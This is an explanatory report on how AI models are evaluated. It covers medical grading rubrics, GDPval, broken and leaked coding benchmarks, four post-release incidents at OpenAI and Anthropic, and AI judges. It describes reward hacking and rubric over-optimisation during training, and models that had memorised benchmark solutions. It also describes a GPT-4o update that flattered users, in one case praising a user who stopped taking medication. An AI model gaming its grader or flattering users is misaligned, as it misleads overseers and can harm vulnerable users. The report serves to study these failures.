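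Wrong doses and thresholds were among the hardest errors to catch, even though the clinicians agreed that these errors mattered. A physician can add a criterion about the paracetamol limit, but nobody can list every wrong number a model might give.

Farrow and colleagues also tried a program that checks each claim in a reply against web searches. They ran it on 380 pairs that the rubrics had scored equally, and it flagged the planted error in about 78% of them. But it also flagged something in 55% of the original replies, and nobody checked whether those flags were correct. The planted errors may also differ from the mistakes that models make on their own.

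### Using one rubric as both a test and a reward signal

A developer can also use the warfarin rubric in training, with the AI judge's scores as the reward signal.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) gives a training formula that also awards points for avoiding faults. Under this formula, the warfarin rubric would have 22 points. Reply A would earn 19 (86%) and Reply B 13 (59%), so their order would stay the same. A refusal to answer would earn 6 points (27%) instead of none. These extra points hardly matter in training, which compares replies to the same prompt, but in a test they would raise the score of a model that often refuses.

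A model can over-optimise a rubric, as it can a reward model, and a high score on that rubric is then weak evidence of good answers. For example, the model could learn to mention a pharmacist in every reply, needed or not, and would never lose points for an overdose like Reply C's.

Yang, Guo and colleagues observed this during training in *Rubric Dropout* (2026). They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on medical rubrics and regularly tested it on difficult HealthBench questions from outside the training set. The cheap AI judge that supplied the rewards and a stronger AI judge both graded the answers. At first both judges' scores rose. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% and then fell, while the cheap judge's score climbed to 72%.

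Mahmoud and colleagues studied the training judge's mistakes by asking three stronger models to check each time a weak judge credited the model with newly meeting a criterion. All three rejected 39% of these new credits early in the medical training and 65% later. With a better training judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. The most common mistake was to pass a reply that did only one of two things a criterion required, which is why the physician in the invented example split the draft.

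A better judge still could not make up for gaps in the rubric. Judges that used the rubric preferred the trained model, but judges without it preferred the version from before training. The trained model's answers were more complete, but also less accurate and less concise. All the judges in both experiments were models, so the results do not directly show what physicians would have preferred.

The usual precaution is to keep some prompts out of training. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes training on 4,000 HealthBench conversations and testing on the other 1,000. This prevents a model from memorising the test prompts, but a trick that works on the training conversations will probably work on the test conversations too, because the same group of physicians wrote both.

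Yang and colleagues instead hid a random selection of the criteria at each training step, so the model could not rely on any one of them. With about half hidden, the stronger judge's average score late in training was 30.1%, compared with 28.2% for ordinary training. *RubricArmor* (2026) presents a way for software to repair faulty rubrics before training starts.

Physicians can also repair machine-written rubrics. In *ClinAlign* (2026), a model trained on physician-revised rubrics did better on HealthBench than one trained on the original drafts. Rubrics that software built from a collection of general health principles worked about as well as the physicians' versions.

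### GDPval: experts compare finished work

Rubrics are harder to write for a slide deck or an engineering drawing, so OpenAI's GDPval, also from 2025, relies on experts to compare whole pieces of work.

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) recruited professionals with an average of 14 years' experience to write 1,320 tasks for *GDPval*, covering 44 occupations. Each task contains a request, often with files attached, and the finished work a professional produced in response. Humans reviewed every task at least three times.

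For 220 of the tasks, other experts from the same occupation compared a model's work with the professional's without being told which was which. They could sometimes have guessed, because OpenAI's models often used em dashes and Grok occasionally mentioned its own name. The best model in 2025, Claude Opus 4.1, equalled or beat the professional in 47.6% of comparisons. The 2026 conference poster for *GDPval* gives a figure of roughly 74% for the top model.

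These comparisons took more than an hour each on average, and Patwardhan and colleagues collected nine per task for every model. That makes 1,980 comparisons per model, or about a year's work for one person, though experts could save some time by ranking several pieces at once.

OpenAI therefore built an automated grader from GPT-5. It agreed with the experts 66% of the time, and the experts agreed with one another 71% of the time. These figures understate the gap, because the measure gives half credit when one side calls a tie and the other picks a winner, so a grader that always called a tie would score at least 50%. Measured from 50%, the grader's agreement with the experts was 16 points, about three-quarters of the 21 points for the experts' agreement with one another.

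The grader was less reliable on work by OpenAI's more capable models, possibly because models tend to favour their own output. Patwardhan and colleagues excluded 12 tasks that the grader could not assess properly, such as those requiring internet access. They still recommend human experts for grading.

GPT-5 did worse when Patwardhan and colleagues cut the prompts to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find certain data. Real requests often lack such details, so a model would probably do worse in an office than it did with the full prompts.

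### Repairing a medical rubric for another country

A rubric may contain mistakes or assume things that are true only where its author works. Hisada and colleagues found both problems when they adapted 79 HealthBench conversations for Japan.

In one conversation, a user from Brazil describes chest pain. The rubric gives 9 points for telling the user to call a Brazilian emergency number. Hisada and colleagues translated the case into Japanese and collected 54 replies from 18 models. None of the replies earned the points. After physicians changed the number in the rubric to Japan's 119, 48 of the same replies earned them. The score of one reply by Claude Opus 5.5 rose from 51% to 84%.

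The average score across all conversations rose by less than three percentage points, and the ranking of the models hardly changed. A developer who looked only at the ranking would have had little reason to suspect a problem.

More than a third of the problems that reviewers corrected were unrelated to Japan. HealthBench's own rubrics contained duplicates, unfinished sentences and penalties that should have been rewards, including −8 points for correct first-aid advice. One rubric gave 7 points for stopping a medicine and deducted 10 for the same thing, apparently because several physicians had contributed criteria and nobody reconciled them.

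GPT-5.5 drafted the Japanese version, and specialists accepted its text for 81% of the criteria. It was good at replacing the names of drugs, guidelines and institutions. But it mostly added detail, so physicians had to cut, split and reweight criteria themselves. Two further physicians then reviewed each case and found a few criteria that were only superficially adapted to Japan. In one, the model had substituted a Japanese institution that did not offer the relevant service.

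### Coding tests that rejected correct solutions

Tests for code need repair too. SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark in METR's study of software maintainers, was already a repaired version of an older benchmark. To make it, OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 problems in 2024, and kept 500.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that 82 of 138 reviewed problems (59.4%) still had serious faults. The review covered problems that the o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers checked each one.

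Some tests were too strict. One problem concerns a program that draws diagrams of code and ignores certain labels. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem's description never mentions, so a working solution that uses another name fails. Other tests covered work that nobody had requested. One description mentions a single bug in a mathematics function, but the tests also check two others that the original programmer fixed at the same time.

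METR's maintainers had found hardly any wrongly rejected solutions. OpenAI picked problems that a strong model kept failing, which probably explains the difference and means that the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. Still, 82 problems are 16% of the benchmark's 500. If a model could pass none of them, its highest possible score would be 83.6%, and the best model had already reached 80.9%.

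### Models that had seen the answers

SWE-bench problems and their solutions come from public code, which AI developers also use as training data. OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them required a setting called `edit_only`, which the description did not clearly specify. The model recalled the setting in its reasoning, along with roughly which version of the software had introduced it.

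OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question a GPT-5.2 chat model, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the benchmark, and all three reproduced parts of the original solutions. Given only a problem's ID number, Gemini produced the changed code and its exact line numbers.

Strict tests make such leaks worse, because a model that has memorized the name `get_annotation` can pass, but one that hasn't seen the answer will probably fail even if it solves the problem.

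OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. The best score on SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited this benchmark too and published the results in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

An automated filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents examined them by running tests and reading the surrounding code, and a researcher made the final decisions. This process identified 200 tasks as broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Five engineers also reviewed each suspicious task and identified 249 as broken (34.1%).

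The engineers and the agents disagreed most about tests that check too little and let incomplete solutions pass. The engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents did so in 4.1%. The engineers judged each task before they looked at the automated analysis. But they reviewed only tasks that the filter had picked out, so any faults in the other 445 were not counted.

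Even by the agents' lower count of broken tasks, only 72.6% of the tasks were sound. The best model passed 80.3%, so it must have passed some of the broken ones, whether through weak tests, good guesses or remembered solutions. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation.

### Why test sets need renewal

A test becomes less useful as models improve, because they pass most of the sound tasks and faulty tasks make up more of the remaining failures. Even a test with no mistakes becomes less useful over time, as published questions and answers end up in training data.

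The correct answers can change too. Hisada and colleagues cite Japan's 2025 guidelines on high blood pressure and its 2026 vaccination policy as reasons to keep updating medical rubrics. An AI judge's knowledge also goes out of date. When Farrow and colleagues added a criterion against invented evidence, their AI judge often marked genuine studies as fake, particularly ones published after its training data ended.

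People also start using models for new tasks. HealthBench Professional exists because clinicians use chatbots for documentation and research, and a test built around patients' questions covers little of that work.

OpenAI now favours tests that experts write in private, and cites GDPval as an example. However, it has published the prompts and files for 220 GDPval tasks and held back the other 1,100, so future models may train on the published ones.

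Scores on a renewed test can't be compared directly with earlier results. If a new model scores higher on a new test, the model may be better or the test may be easier. To find out which, the developer has to run the old model on the new test. For a test like GDPval, that means paying experts to judge the old model's work as well.

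## Which faults did people notice after the tests had passed?

Developers often learn what a test set lacks from people already using the model. In four incidents in 2025 and 2026, OpenAI or Anthropic released something that had passed its checks, people noticed a problem, and the company later published an explanation. Two of the incidents, a ChatGPT update that flattered its users and a habit of mentioning goblins, came from fine-tuning. The two at Anthropic came from the servers that run its Claude models and from changes to its coding product. These two involved no retraining, so they are relevant only to the question of what tests cover.

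### ChatGPT's flattering update, April 2025

OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, in about a year. Its staff often tested many small training changes separately, then combined them and evaluated the result. The April update combined changes to how the model used feedback, memory and recent data, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

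For their New York Times article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. By their account, engineers made many candidate versions, kept the handful with the highest scores for intelligence and safety, and tried those on some users in A/B tests. Users preferred the replies of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

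HH also had to go through a vibe check by Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone. A member of the team said HH felt off. It was too eager to keep conversations going, and it validated users in over-the-top language.

Accounts differ on how clearly the testers identified the problem. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some expert testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that Model Behavior had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true, since a Slack conversation is not a formal finding, and OpenAI acknowledges that its staff had been discussing the risk for a while. The difference matters for judging the decision, because a manager can more easily overrule a vague feeling than a named fault that violates the company's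 own Model Spec.

OpenAI released HH to everyone because the users in the A/B test had liked it. A week later the company described this as "the wrong call".

HH could pass the formal checks because none of them measured flattery. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users, whereas a flattering model can harm users with no bad intent. OpenAI also had tests for hallucination and deception, but used them more to track progress than to block a release. Its research on emotional reliance was not yet part of the release process. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that some AI experts were astonished that the company had no test for sycophancy, because Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

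The A/B test was a weak check for flattery because OpenAI judges such tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of rating it had just used to train the model. If people give a thumbs-up to flattery, training on their ratings makes the model more flattering, and it then scores better on the test. Return visits have a similar weakness, because people may come back for the praise. A good result on either measure therefore could not rule out the fault that the testers had sensed.

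The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Complaints started right away. One user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", and ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. VentureBeat's *Ex-OpenAI CEO and power users sound alarm over AI sycophancy* lists Emmett Shear, who had run OpenAI for 72 hours, among the critics. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects more serious examples. In one, a user told ChatGPT that they had stopped taking their medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls, and it replied that it was proud of them for speaking their truth.

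By Sunday OpenAI had seen enough problems with HH to act. It changed the system prompt, the instructions a developer gives a model before each conversation, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version of the model. The restoration took about 24 hours, so most users had HH for around four days.

OpenAI has never fully settled the cause in public. The teams that met on the Monday concluded that they had given too much weight in training to exchanges that users liked, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, likewise blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. In a longer, more cautious account on 2 May, OpenAI said that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but that together they had weakened the main reward signal, through the kind of shift in weights described earlier. It added that the model's memory of past conversations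 sometimes made the flattery worse. Georgetown Law also cites a statement by Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, that the update had launched with a system message that had unintended effects. OpenAI has published neither the weights nor an experiment that separates these causes.

OpenAI went back to GG, an earlier update from late March, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG was sycophantic too. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had admitted that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too flattering. But GG was better than its predecessors at mathematics, science and coding, and OpenAI did not want to lose those gains.

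An earlier sign came in March, when Altman and other executives received a series of puzzling emails from people who were having extraordinary conversations with ChatGPT and said it understood them as no person ever had. These people were not complaining. Some of the users most affected by a sycophantic model will enjoy it, so a company that waits for complaints will not hear from them, and its A/B tests will count them as satisfied customers.

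OpenAI promised to formally approve a model's behaviour before each launch and to treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as possible reasons to stop one. It committed to blocking launches over qualitative concerns even when the A/B results looked good. It would add sycophancy tests to the release process and might release some updates first to volunteers who wanted to give direct feedback. It also promised to announce small updates. It had not proactively announced the April update because it expected the change to be subtle.

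Deciding how much power testers should have is harder than the promise suggests. In *Evaluation blind spots and eliciting moving targets*, an essay on a Columbia University statistics blog, Jessica accepts that experts may notice subtle changes better than benchmarks or crowds of raters do. But she doubts that people's judgements about a model's personality are stable, or that they reliably indicate how risky an update is. To answer her, OpenAI would have to publish how often its testers object to versions that later cause no trouble. If they felt that something was off about half the candidates, their unease about HH would be weak evidence of a problem.

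A vague objection can still be a good reason to investigate. OpenAI could have delayed HH for a few days while someone worked out what the testers were reacting to and counted how often it happened. In the next incident, a researcher's hunch led to that sort of count, although after the release.

### Goblins, November 2025 to April 2026

OpenAI took much longer to explain a far more trivial fault, a model's habit of mentioning goblins. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the story back to the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, when users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. Staff began to check for specific verbal tics. A safety researcher had noticed a few "goblins" and "gremlins" in the model's replies and asked the investigators to include those words.

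The hunch was right. Since the launch, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI contrasts the habit with faults that show up as a falling test score or a sudden jump in a training measure. This one developed gradually, and a single "little goblin" in an answer could even be charming.

The words were still rare, so the figures did not look especially alarming. A few months later, GPT-5.4 brought a bigger increase. Users and staff both noticed it, and OpenAI investigated again.

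This time the analysts found that mentions of goblins were concentrated in one of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose. This personality, "Nerdy", came with an instruction to be playful and to enjoy the strangeness of the world. Nerdy produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's replies but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins, so the average Nerdy reply had about 78 times as many mentions as the average non-Nerdy reply. A general fashion on the internet would have spread them more evenly.

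The instruction partly explained this, but the habit had also grown from one model to the next, which suggested that training contributed. OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers that the model had written during reinforcement learning. Codex compared those containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that contained neither word. The reward signal that OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It gave higher scores to the answers with those words in 76.2% of the datasets.

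OpenAI had applied this reward only when the Nerdy instruction was present, but mentions of goblins rose during training by nearly the same proportion with or without the instruction.

Supervised fine-tuning then made the problem worse, because developers often reuse a model's own answers as training examples. Once reinforcement learning had made goblins more common, some of these examples mentioned them, and a model trained to imitate the examples became even more likely to mention goblins. OpenAI searched the fine-tuning examples for GPT-5.5 and found many with creature words. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were also tics, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

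Nobody intended the Nerdy reward to favour goblins. OpenAI's account does not explain how the company built it. Human judgements may have shaped the reward directly, or an AI judge may have applied a description of the personality.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, about four months after the first count. It also removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, whose training had started before anyone found the cause. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did without that personality. This would be expected if the pattern had spread through the training data.

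As soon as OpenAI employees began to test GPT-5.5 in Codex, they noticed that it kept mentioning goblins. As a stopgap, they added an instruction to Codex's prompt to avoid goblins and several other creatures, real and imaginary, unless they were clearly relevant to the user's question. The public found the instruction before OpenAI had explained it. Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’* located the text in a document that OpenAI had posted on GitHub, a site for sharing code. According to Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy*, so many people were talking about the creatures that OpenAI apparently felt it had to explain them.

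The investigation gave OpenAI new tools for auditing its models' behaviour and tracing a habit to its source. These tools may matter more than the goblins did, since the same mechanism could also spread a habit of overstating certainty or agreeing with the user.

### Claude's servers, August and September 2025

In early August 2025, some users began to report that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* attributes this to three bugs in the systems that run the model.

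The first fault began on 5 August, when some ordinary requests to Anthropic's Sonnet 4 model went by mistake to servers the company was preparing for very long inputs. At first it affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to how they spread traffic between servers, and in the worst hour, two days later, the share reached 16%.

On 25 August, Anthropic introduced a faulty setting on some of its servers. The setting occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that rarely belong in the answer, so someone who wrote in English might find a Thai greeting in the middle of the reply, and programmers sometimes got code with obvious syntax errors.

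The remaining bug was the hardest to find. To save time, Anthropic's software used an approximate method to pick out the most probable next tokens. In certain configurations the method returned completely wrong results, and it could drop the most probable token. A workaround from December 2024 had been hiding the fault. In August 2025 engineers rewrote the code and removed the workaround, believing that they had fixed the underlying problem. The bug could then appear or disappear depending on which operations ran before it, or on whether someone had switched on a debugging tool, so the same prompt might work once and fail the next time.

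Anthropic normally checks such changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance measures. Engineers also try the model by hand, and the company releases changes to a small group first. None of these checks caught the bugs. Anthropic says this is partly because Claude often recovers well from an isolated mistake, so a benchmark that scores only the final answer may miss it. The company also admits that it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations.

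The first bug could have changed a test score only slightly. If Anthropic had sent 1,000 test prompts through the affected system in early August, about eight would have reached the wrong servers. Even if the model had failed all eight because of this, its score would have dropped by about 0.8 percentage points, well within the chance variation for a test of that size.

The routing was "sticky", so once a request had gone to the wrong server, the follow-up messages usually went there too. A fault that was tiny on average could therefore spoil a whole conversation. About 30% of those who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message sent to the wrong server.

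Anthropic opened its investigation in late August, when complaints had become too frequent and persistent to be normal variation. Engineers could not freely read the conversations that had gone wrong, because the company's privacy rules restrict access, especially to chats that users have not submitted as feedback. The symptoms also varied between platforms. Users disagreed about whether anything was wrong, though many of them were correct about their own experience.

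Anthropic made the repairs between 2 and 16 September, though one rollout, on Amazon's platform, was unfinished when it published its account. The company added a test for unexpected characters to its release process and developed evaluations that more reliably distinguish a working system from a broken one. It also decided to run quality tests continuously on the servers that customers use, because a test on a separate, correctly configured machine cannot detect that real requests are going to the wrong place.

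### Claude Code, March and April 2026

Users complained again the following spring, this time mainly about Claude Code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* again describes three changes, but only one of them was a bug in the usual sense.

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default setting for how long Claude reasons before it acts, from high effort to medium. Some users had complained that Claude thought for so long that it seemed frozen. Anthropic's tests had shown that answers would get slightly worse, but the company judged the gain in speed worth it. Users disagreed, and Anthropic reversed the decision on 7 April. The tests could not measure how much the drop in quality would matter to someone writing a difficult program.

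Engineers introduced the bug on 26 March, while trying to make it cheaper to resume a session after more than an hour's break. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation so that the model can refer back to why it made each edit. The change was meant to clear the old reasoning once, but it cleared it on every turn for the rest of the session. Claude kept working with less and less record of what it had been trying to do, and users described it as forgetful and repetitive. The clearing also meant that the system had to reprocess more text each turn, which probably explains why people were reaching their usage limits sooner.

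When Anthropic released its Opus 4.7 model on 16 April, it added an instruction to Claude Code's prompt that set limits of 25 words between actions and 100 words in most final answers. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no decline. But the instruction, combined with other changes to the prompt, made the model's code worse. Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

Users noticed a decline well before Anthropic could explain it. The most prominent complaint, posted on GitHub, claimed that Claude could no longer be trusted with complex engineering and supported this with an analysis of stored sessions. PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* links the account that posted it to a senior director of AI at the chip company AMD. In Nolan's *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* (2026), the security specialist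 Dave Kennedy reports that his team measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code.

Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, replied to the GitHub analysis in early April and copied his reply to the forum Hacker News. He said the count might be wrong because Claude Code had recently stopped displaying the model's reasoning, so stored sessions might contain none even though the model was still reasoning. He attributed the real changes to new settings, including the lower default effort, and explained how to raise it. Another user objected that Claude rushed its work even at high effort. Cherny, replying while the caching bug was active, asked for reports from the affected sessions so that his team could see whether there was a fault or whether the behaviour was "within variance".

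Anthropic had some reason to be cautious. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) mentions a rival theory that people had become used to a tool that once seemed magical and now noticed its flaws. Many users also went beyond the evidence in believing that Anthropic was secretly weakening Claude to save computing power. The company denied this, and its investigation found other causes. The users were right that something had changed, but few of them had any way to tell what it was.

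Nolan reports that Anthropic's first public responses implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. Some customers felt "gaslit" and cancelled their subscriptions. Kennedy welcomed the eventual explanation but thought a month was too long to wait.

Of the four cases, this incident is also the best evidence against relying on people. The caching bug got past several human code reviewers and staff who were using the product, as well as automated reviews and tests. Two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce, one by hiding the bug in most command-line sessions, and the engineers needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

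When Anthropic later gave the models the faulty code change and the other code it depended on, Opus 4.7 found the bug but Opus 4.6 did not. The test was favourable to Opus 4.7 because the investigators already knew which change to show it. Anthropic also does not report how many false alarms the model would raise on harmless changes. Still, the human reviewers had approved the same change. Opus 4.7 came out three weeks after the bug was released, and Anthropic has released stronger models since.

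An automated test also identified the harmful instruction about length. Anthropic removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a wider set of evaluations than it had before the release. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic therefore had a test that could detect the fault, but ran it too late, and only because people were complaining.

Anthropic now runs a broad set of evaluations on each model whenever it changes Claude Code's system prompt. Changes that might make the model less capable get a longer trial and a gradual release. More of the company's staff will use the exact public version, because an experiment on internal servers had helped to hide the caching bug. The company is also giving its automated code reviewer access to more of the surrounding code.

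*An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (Willison, 2026), a comment on Anthropic's post of the same title, stresses that the models did not cause the problems. The faults were in the harness, the software that surrounds a model and supplies its instructions and history. A benchmark that sends questions directly to the model would have missed all three changes, however good its questions.

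### Who noticed, and how quickly

| Incident | Source of the fault | Who noticed | Time to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering GPT-4o update | Fine-tuning | Expert testers before release, users after it | About 4 days |
| Goblins | Fine-tuning | Users, a safety researcher and other staff | About 5 months, partly with a stopgap |
| Claude, 2025 | Servers | Users | About 6 weeks |
| Claude Code, 2026 | Product settings and code | Users | Nearly 7 weeks |

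Ordinary users and the companies' own staff noticed these faults. In the GPT-4o case, the staff included expert testers who tried the model before release. None of the published accounts credits contract raters with discovering any of the faults.

That is weaker evidence against contract raters than it may seem. All four incidents became public because something went wrong after release, and a company has little reason to publicise a fault that a rater caught in time. Raters may also have marked down flattering replies or silly metaphors without anyone reporting it, because their judgements usually reach the developer as scores. The format of the work also hides some faults. A rater who compares two replies cannot tell that "goblin" has become nearly three times as common, and will not see a bug that begins after an hour's break. By September 2026, Project Lily's raters had instructions to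 look for sycophancy, but OpenAI had known about the problem for more than a year by then.

The fault in the GPT-4o update was obvious and had arrived with a single release, so OpenAI could quickly restore the previous version before it understood the cause. The goblins had built up over several models, so there was no unaffected version to restore. Anthropic's faults overlapped, and each affected a different group of users over a different period. In both years, the company found the first complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation.

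Combinations caused trouble in three of the four incidents. The changes in the GPT-4o update had looked good individually, the limit on Claude Code's answers caused harm in combination with other instructions, and the old workaround on Anthropic's servers had concealed a different bug. Testing each change separately does not cover these interactions. Ten independent changes already make 45 possible pairs, so a developer has to test the combined version and can rarely test every combination of the changes in it.

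### How a complaint becomes a test

Complaints are usually impressions, such as "it feels off" or "Claude has got worse". Before anyone can test for the fault, somebody has to decide what to count. OpenAI's investigators turned the complaint about overfamiliarity into a list of words. The GitHub analysis compared how often Claude read code with how often it edited code, and collected phrases that seemed to accompany careless work.

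Some complaints cannot be checked by counting words. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to writing automated tests, recommends tasks on which two experts would independently agree whether the model had passed. A test that counts mentions of goblins easily meets this standard, but a test for excessive flattery does not until someone has written down how much praise is appropriate, for example for a mediocre business plan.

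The next step is to break the count down, for example by date, model version, platform or setting. Counting every mention of goblins across ChatGPT would show that the habit was growing, but the breakdown by personality showed where to look. A developer that cannot read the relevant conversations may not be able to do this. Anthropic's privacy rules slowed its investigation in 2025, whereas OpenAI pays people to read real chats for Project Lily.

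To find the cause of a cluster, investigators change one thing and keep the rest fixed, as Anthropic did when it removed lines from the Claude Code prompt. OpenAI compared answers to the same task with and without the creature words. This is slightly weaker evidence, because answers with goblins may also have been more playful in other ways, and the playfulness may have been what raised the reward. This hardly mattered for the repair, because the reward encouraged goblins in either case.

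Once people notice a fault, someone writes a test for it. Anthropic suggests starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks based on real failures found in the bug tracker and customer support requests. Each task should have a reference solution, a known good answer that proves the task is possible and the grader works. If a strong model fails a task in all 100 attempts, the task itself is probably broken.

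The guide also advises including cases where the behaviour is appropriate. A test that penalises every creature word would lead a developer to remove goblins even from fairy tales, and the mentions of frogs in OpenAI's case were mostly appropriate. A test of sycophancy likewise needs some excellent business plans that the model ought to praise. After OpenAI made GPT-5 less validating, some users complained that it was colder and said they felt they had lost a friend. They may have preferred the flattery, but a test that measures only excessive praise cannot show whether a model has become too harsh.

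Developers have to repeat each task to catch faults that come and go. Suppose a bug lowers a model's success rate on a task from 99% to 90%. A single attempt will probably succeed with or without the bug, but the chance of ten successes in a row falls from about 90% to 35%. Anthropic recommends measuring whether every attempt succeeds for products that have to work every time. It also expects regression tests to pass nearly 100% of the time, so that any decline stands out.

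By August 2025, when it released GPT-5, OpenAI was measuring the flattery that users had complained about. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), its safety report on the model, describes an offline test with fixed messages that resemble real traffic and might provoke a sycophantic reply. GPT-4o scored 0.145 and the main GPT-5 model 0.052, where lower is better. OpenAI also measured a random sample of replies in early A/B tests and found sycophancy 69% less common with GPT-5 than with GPT-4o for free users, and 75% less common for paying users.

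This comparison used the latest version of GPT-4o, not HH, the update that OpenAI had withdrawn. The system card gives no score for HH, so outsiders cannot tell whether the new test would have stopped it. When a test is written after an incident, the obvious check is to run it on the model that caused the incident. Anthropic did something similar when it showed Opus 4.7 the faulty code.

OpenAI also used a sycophancy score as a reward signal in training. This was a reasonable way to get a more lasting repair, because OpenAI had found that a system prompt is easy to change but has less effect than post-training. However, it risks the over-optimisation described earlier, since the model can keep any form of flattery that the grader misses. The sample of real traffic gives some protection because the prompts are new, but the grader may miss the same kinds of flattery there.

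Some tests took longer to introduce. Altman received the emails about extraordinary conversations in March 2025. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* records that the company introduced new evaluation sets in October, which included emotional reliance on the chatbot. More than 170 mental health experts had worked with OpenAI to improve how ChatGPT recognises and responds to distress. These experts could identify problems that complaints would miss, because a user who has come to depend on a chatbot may see nothing wrong.

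Jessica compares this way of working to a game of whack-a-mole. Whenever developers add a new kind of feedback, they may have to search the model's whole behaviour for new problems, and people keep finding new uses that change what counts as a problem. She doubts that any final set of tests will cover everything, and Anthropic's experience supports her. In September 2025 the company promised more sensitive evaluations and continuous checks on its real servers. The Claude Code faults began less than six months later, and one of them occurred only in sessions left idle for over an hour.

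## Can an AI judge replace the human rater?

Developers already use AI judges for much of the grading that raters once did, including on HealthBench and GDPval. A judge can replace a rater if it makes roughly the same decisions as a good rater, even on answers that are hard to assess. Results vary widely with the judge's task and the people researchers compare it with.

### How developers set up a judge

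An AI judge is usually a general-purpose language model with a prompt that describes the grading task. For a comparison, the prompt contains the conversation, two replies labelled A and B, and criteria such as accuracy, helpfulness and tone. The model then writes a sentence or two of reasoning, followed by a verdict of A, B or tie.

A judge can also score one reply at a time, for example from 1 to 5. Developers can get a finer score by averaging the five digits, weighted by the probability the judge assigns to each. If it gives 10% to "3", 60% to "4" and 30% to "5", the score is 0.1 × 3 + 0.6 × 4 + 0.3 × 5 = 4.2. This separates replies that would all have received a 4.

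Judging an agent takes a longer prompt. *Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues, 2026) gave its judges the agent's instructions, its list of tools and everything that had happened so far. The judge had to look for errors in the agent's latest step and write a short critique before labelling the step.

AI judges have known biases. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) notes that the order of two replies can affect the verdict and that models tend to favour their own writing. Developers therefore shuffle the order, choose a judge from a different model family, or average the scores of several judges.

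If a judge grades the same answers differently from people, the developer can calibrate it by rewording the criteria, adding graded examples to the prompt, or training it on people's decisions, as GlobalLogic was apparently doing with its raters' work.

A finished AI judge can grade tests or supply training feedback, either as comparisons for training a reward model or directly as the reward. A consistent mistake does more harm in training than in testing because reinforcement learning can amplify it.

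### The case for AI judges

The most obvious advantage of an AI judge is cost. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) needed roughly 18,000 judgements for its main experiments. The whole study used about $2,000 of Google's Gemini models, and that sum also covered other work such as rewriting answers. At Project Lily's minimum rate, $2,000 would buy 40 hours of a rater's time, or about eight seconds per judgement. The professionals on *Counsel* needed 20 to 30 minutes to review each agent's run, even though an AI judge had already marked the suspicious steps.

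AI judges can also be more consistent than people, but consistency does not guarantee accuracy. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* cites a study in which two small judges gave highly repeatable scores that correlated only weakly with people's.

On some tasks, AI judges score work much as experts do. In *SecRespond* (2026), a test of how well AI agents respond to computer break-ins, a security expert graded work on 60 checkpoints without seeing the scores of three AI judges. The expert's and the judges' scores were within one point of each other on 98% of the checkpoints.

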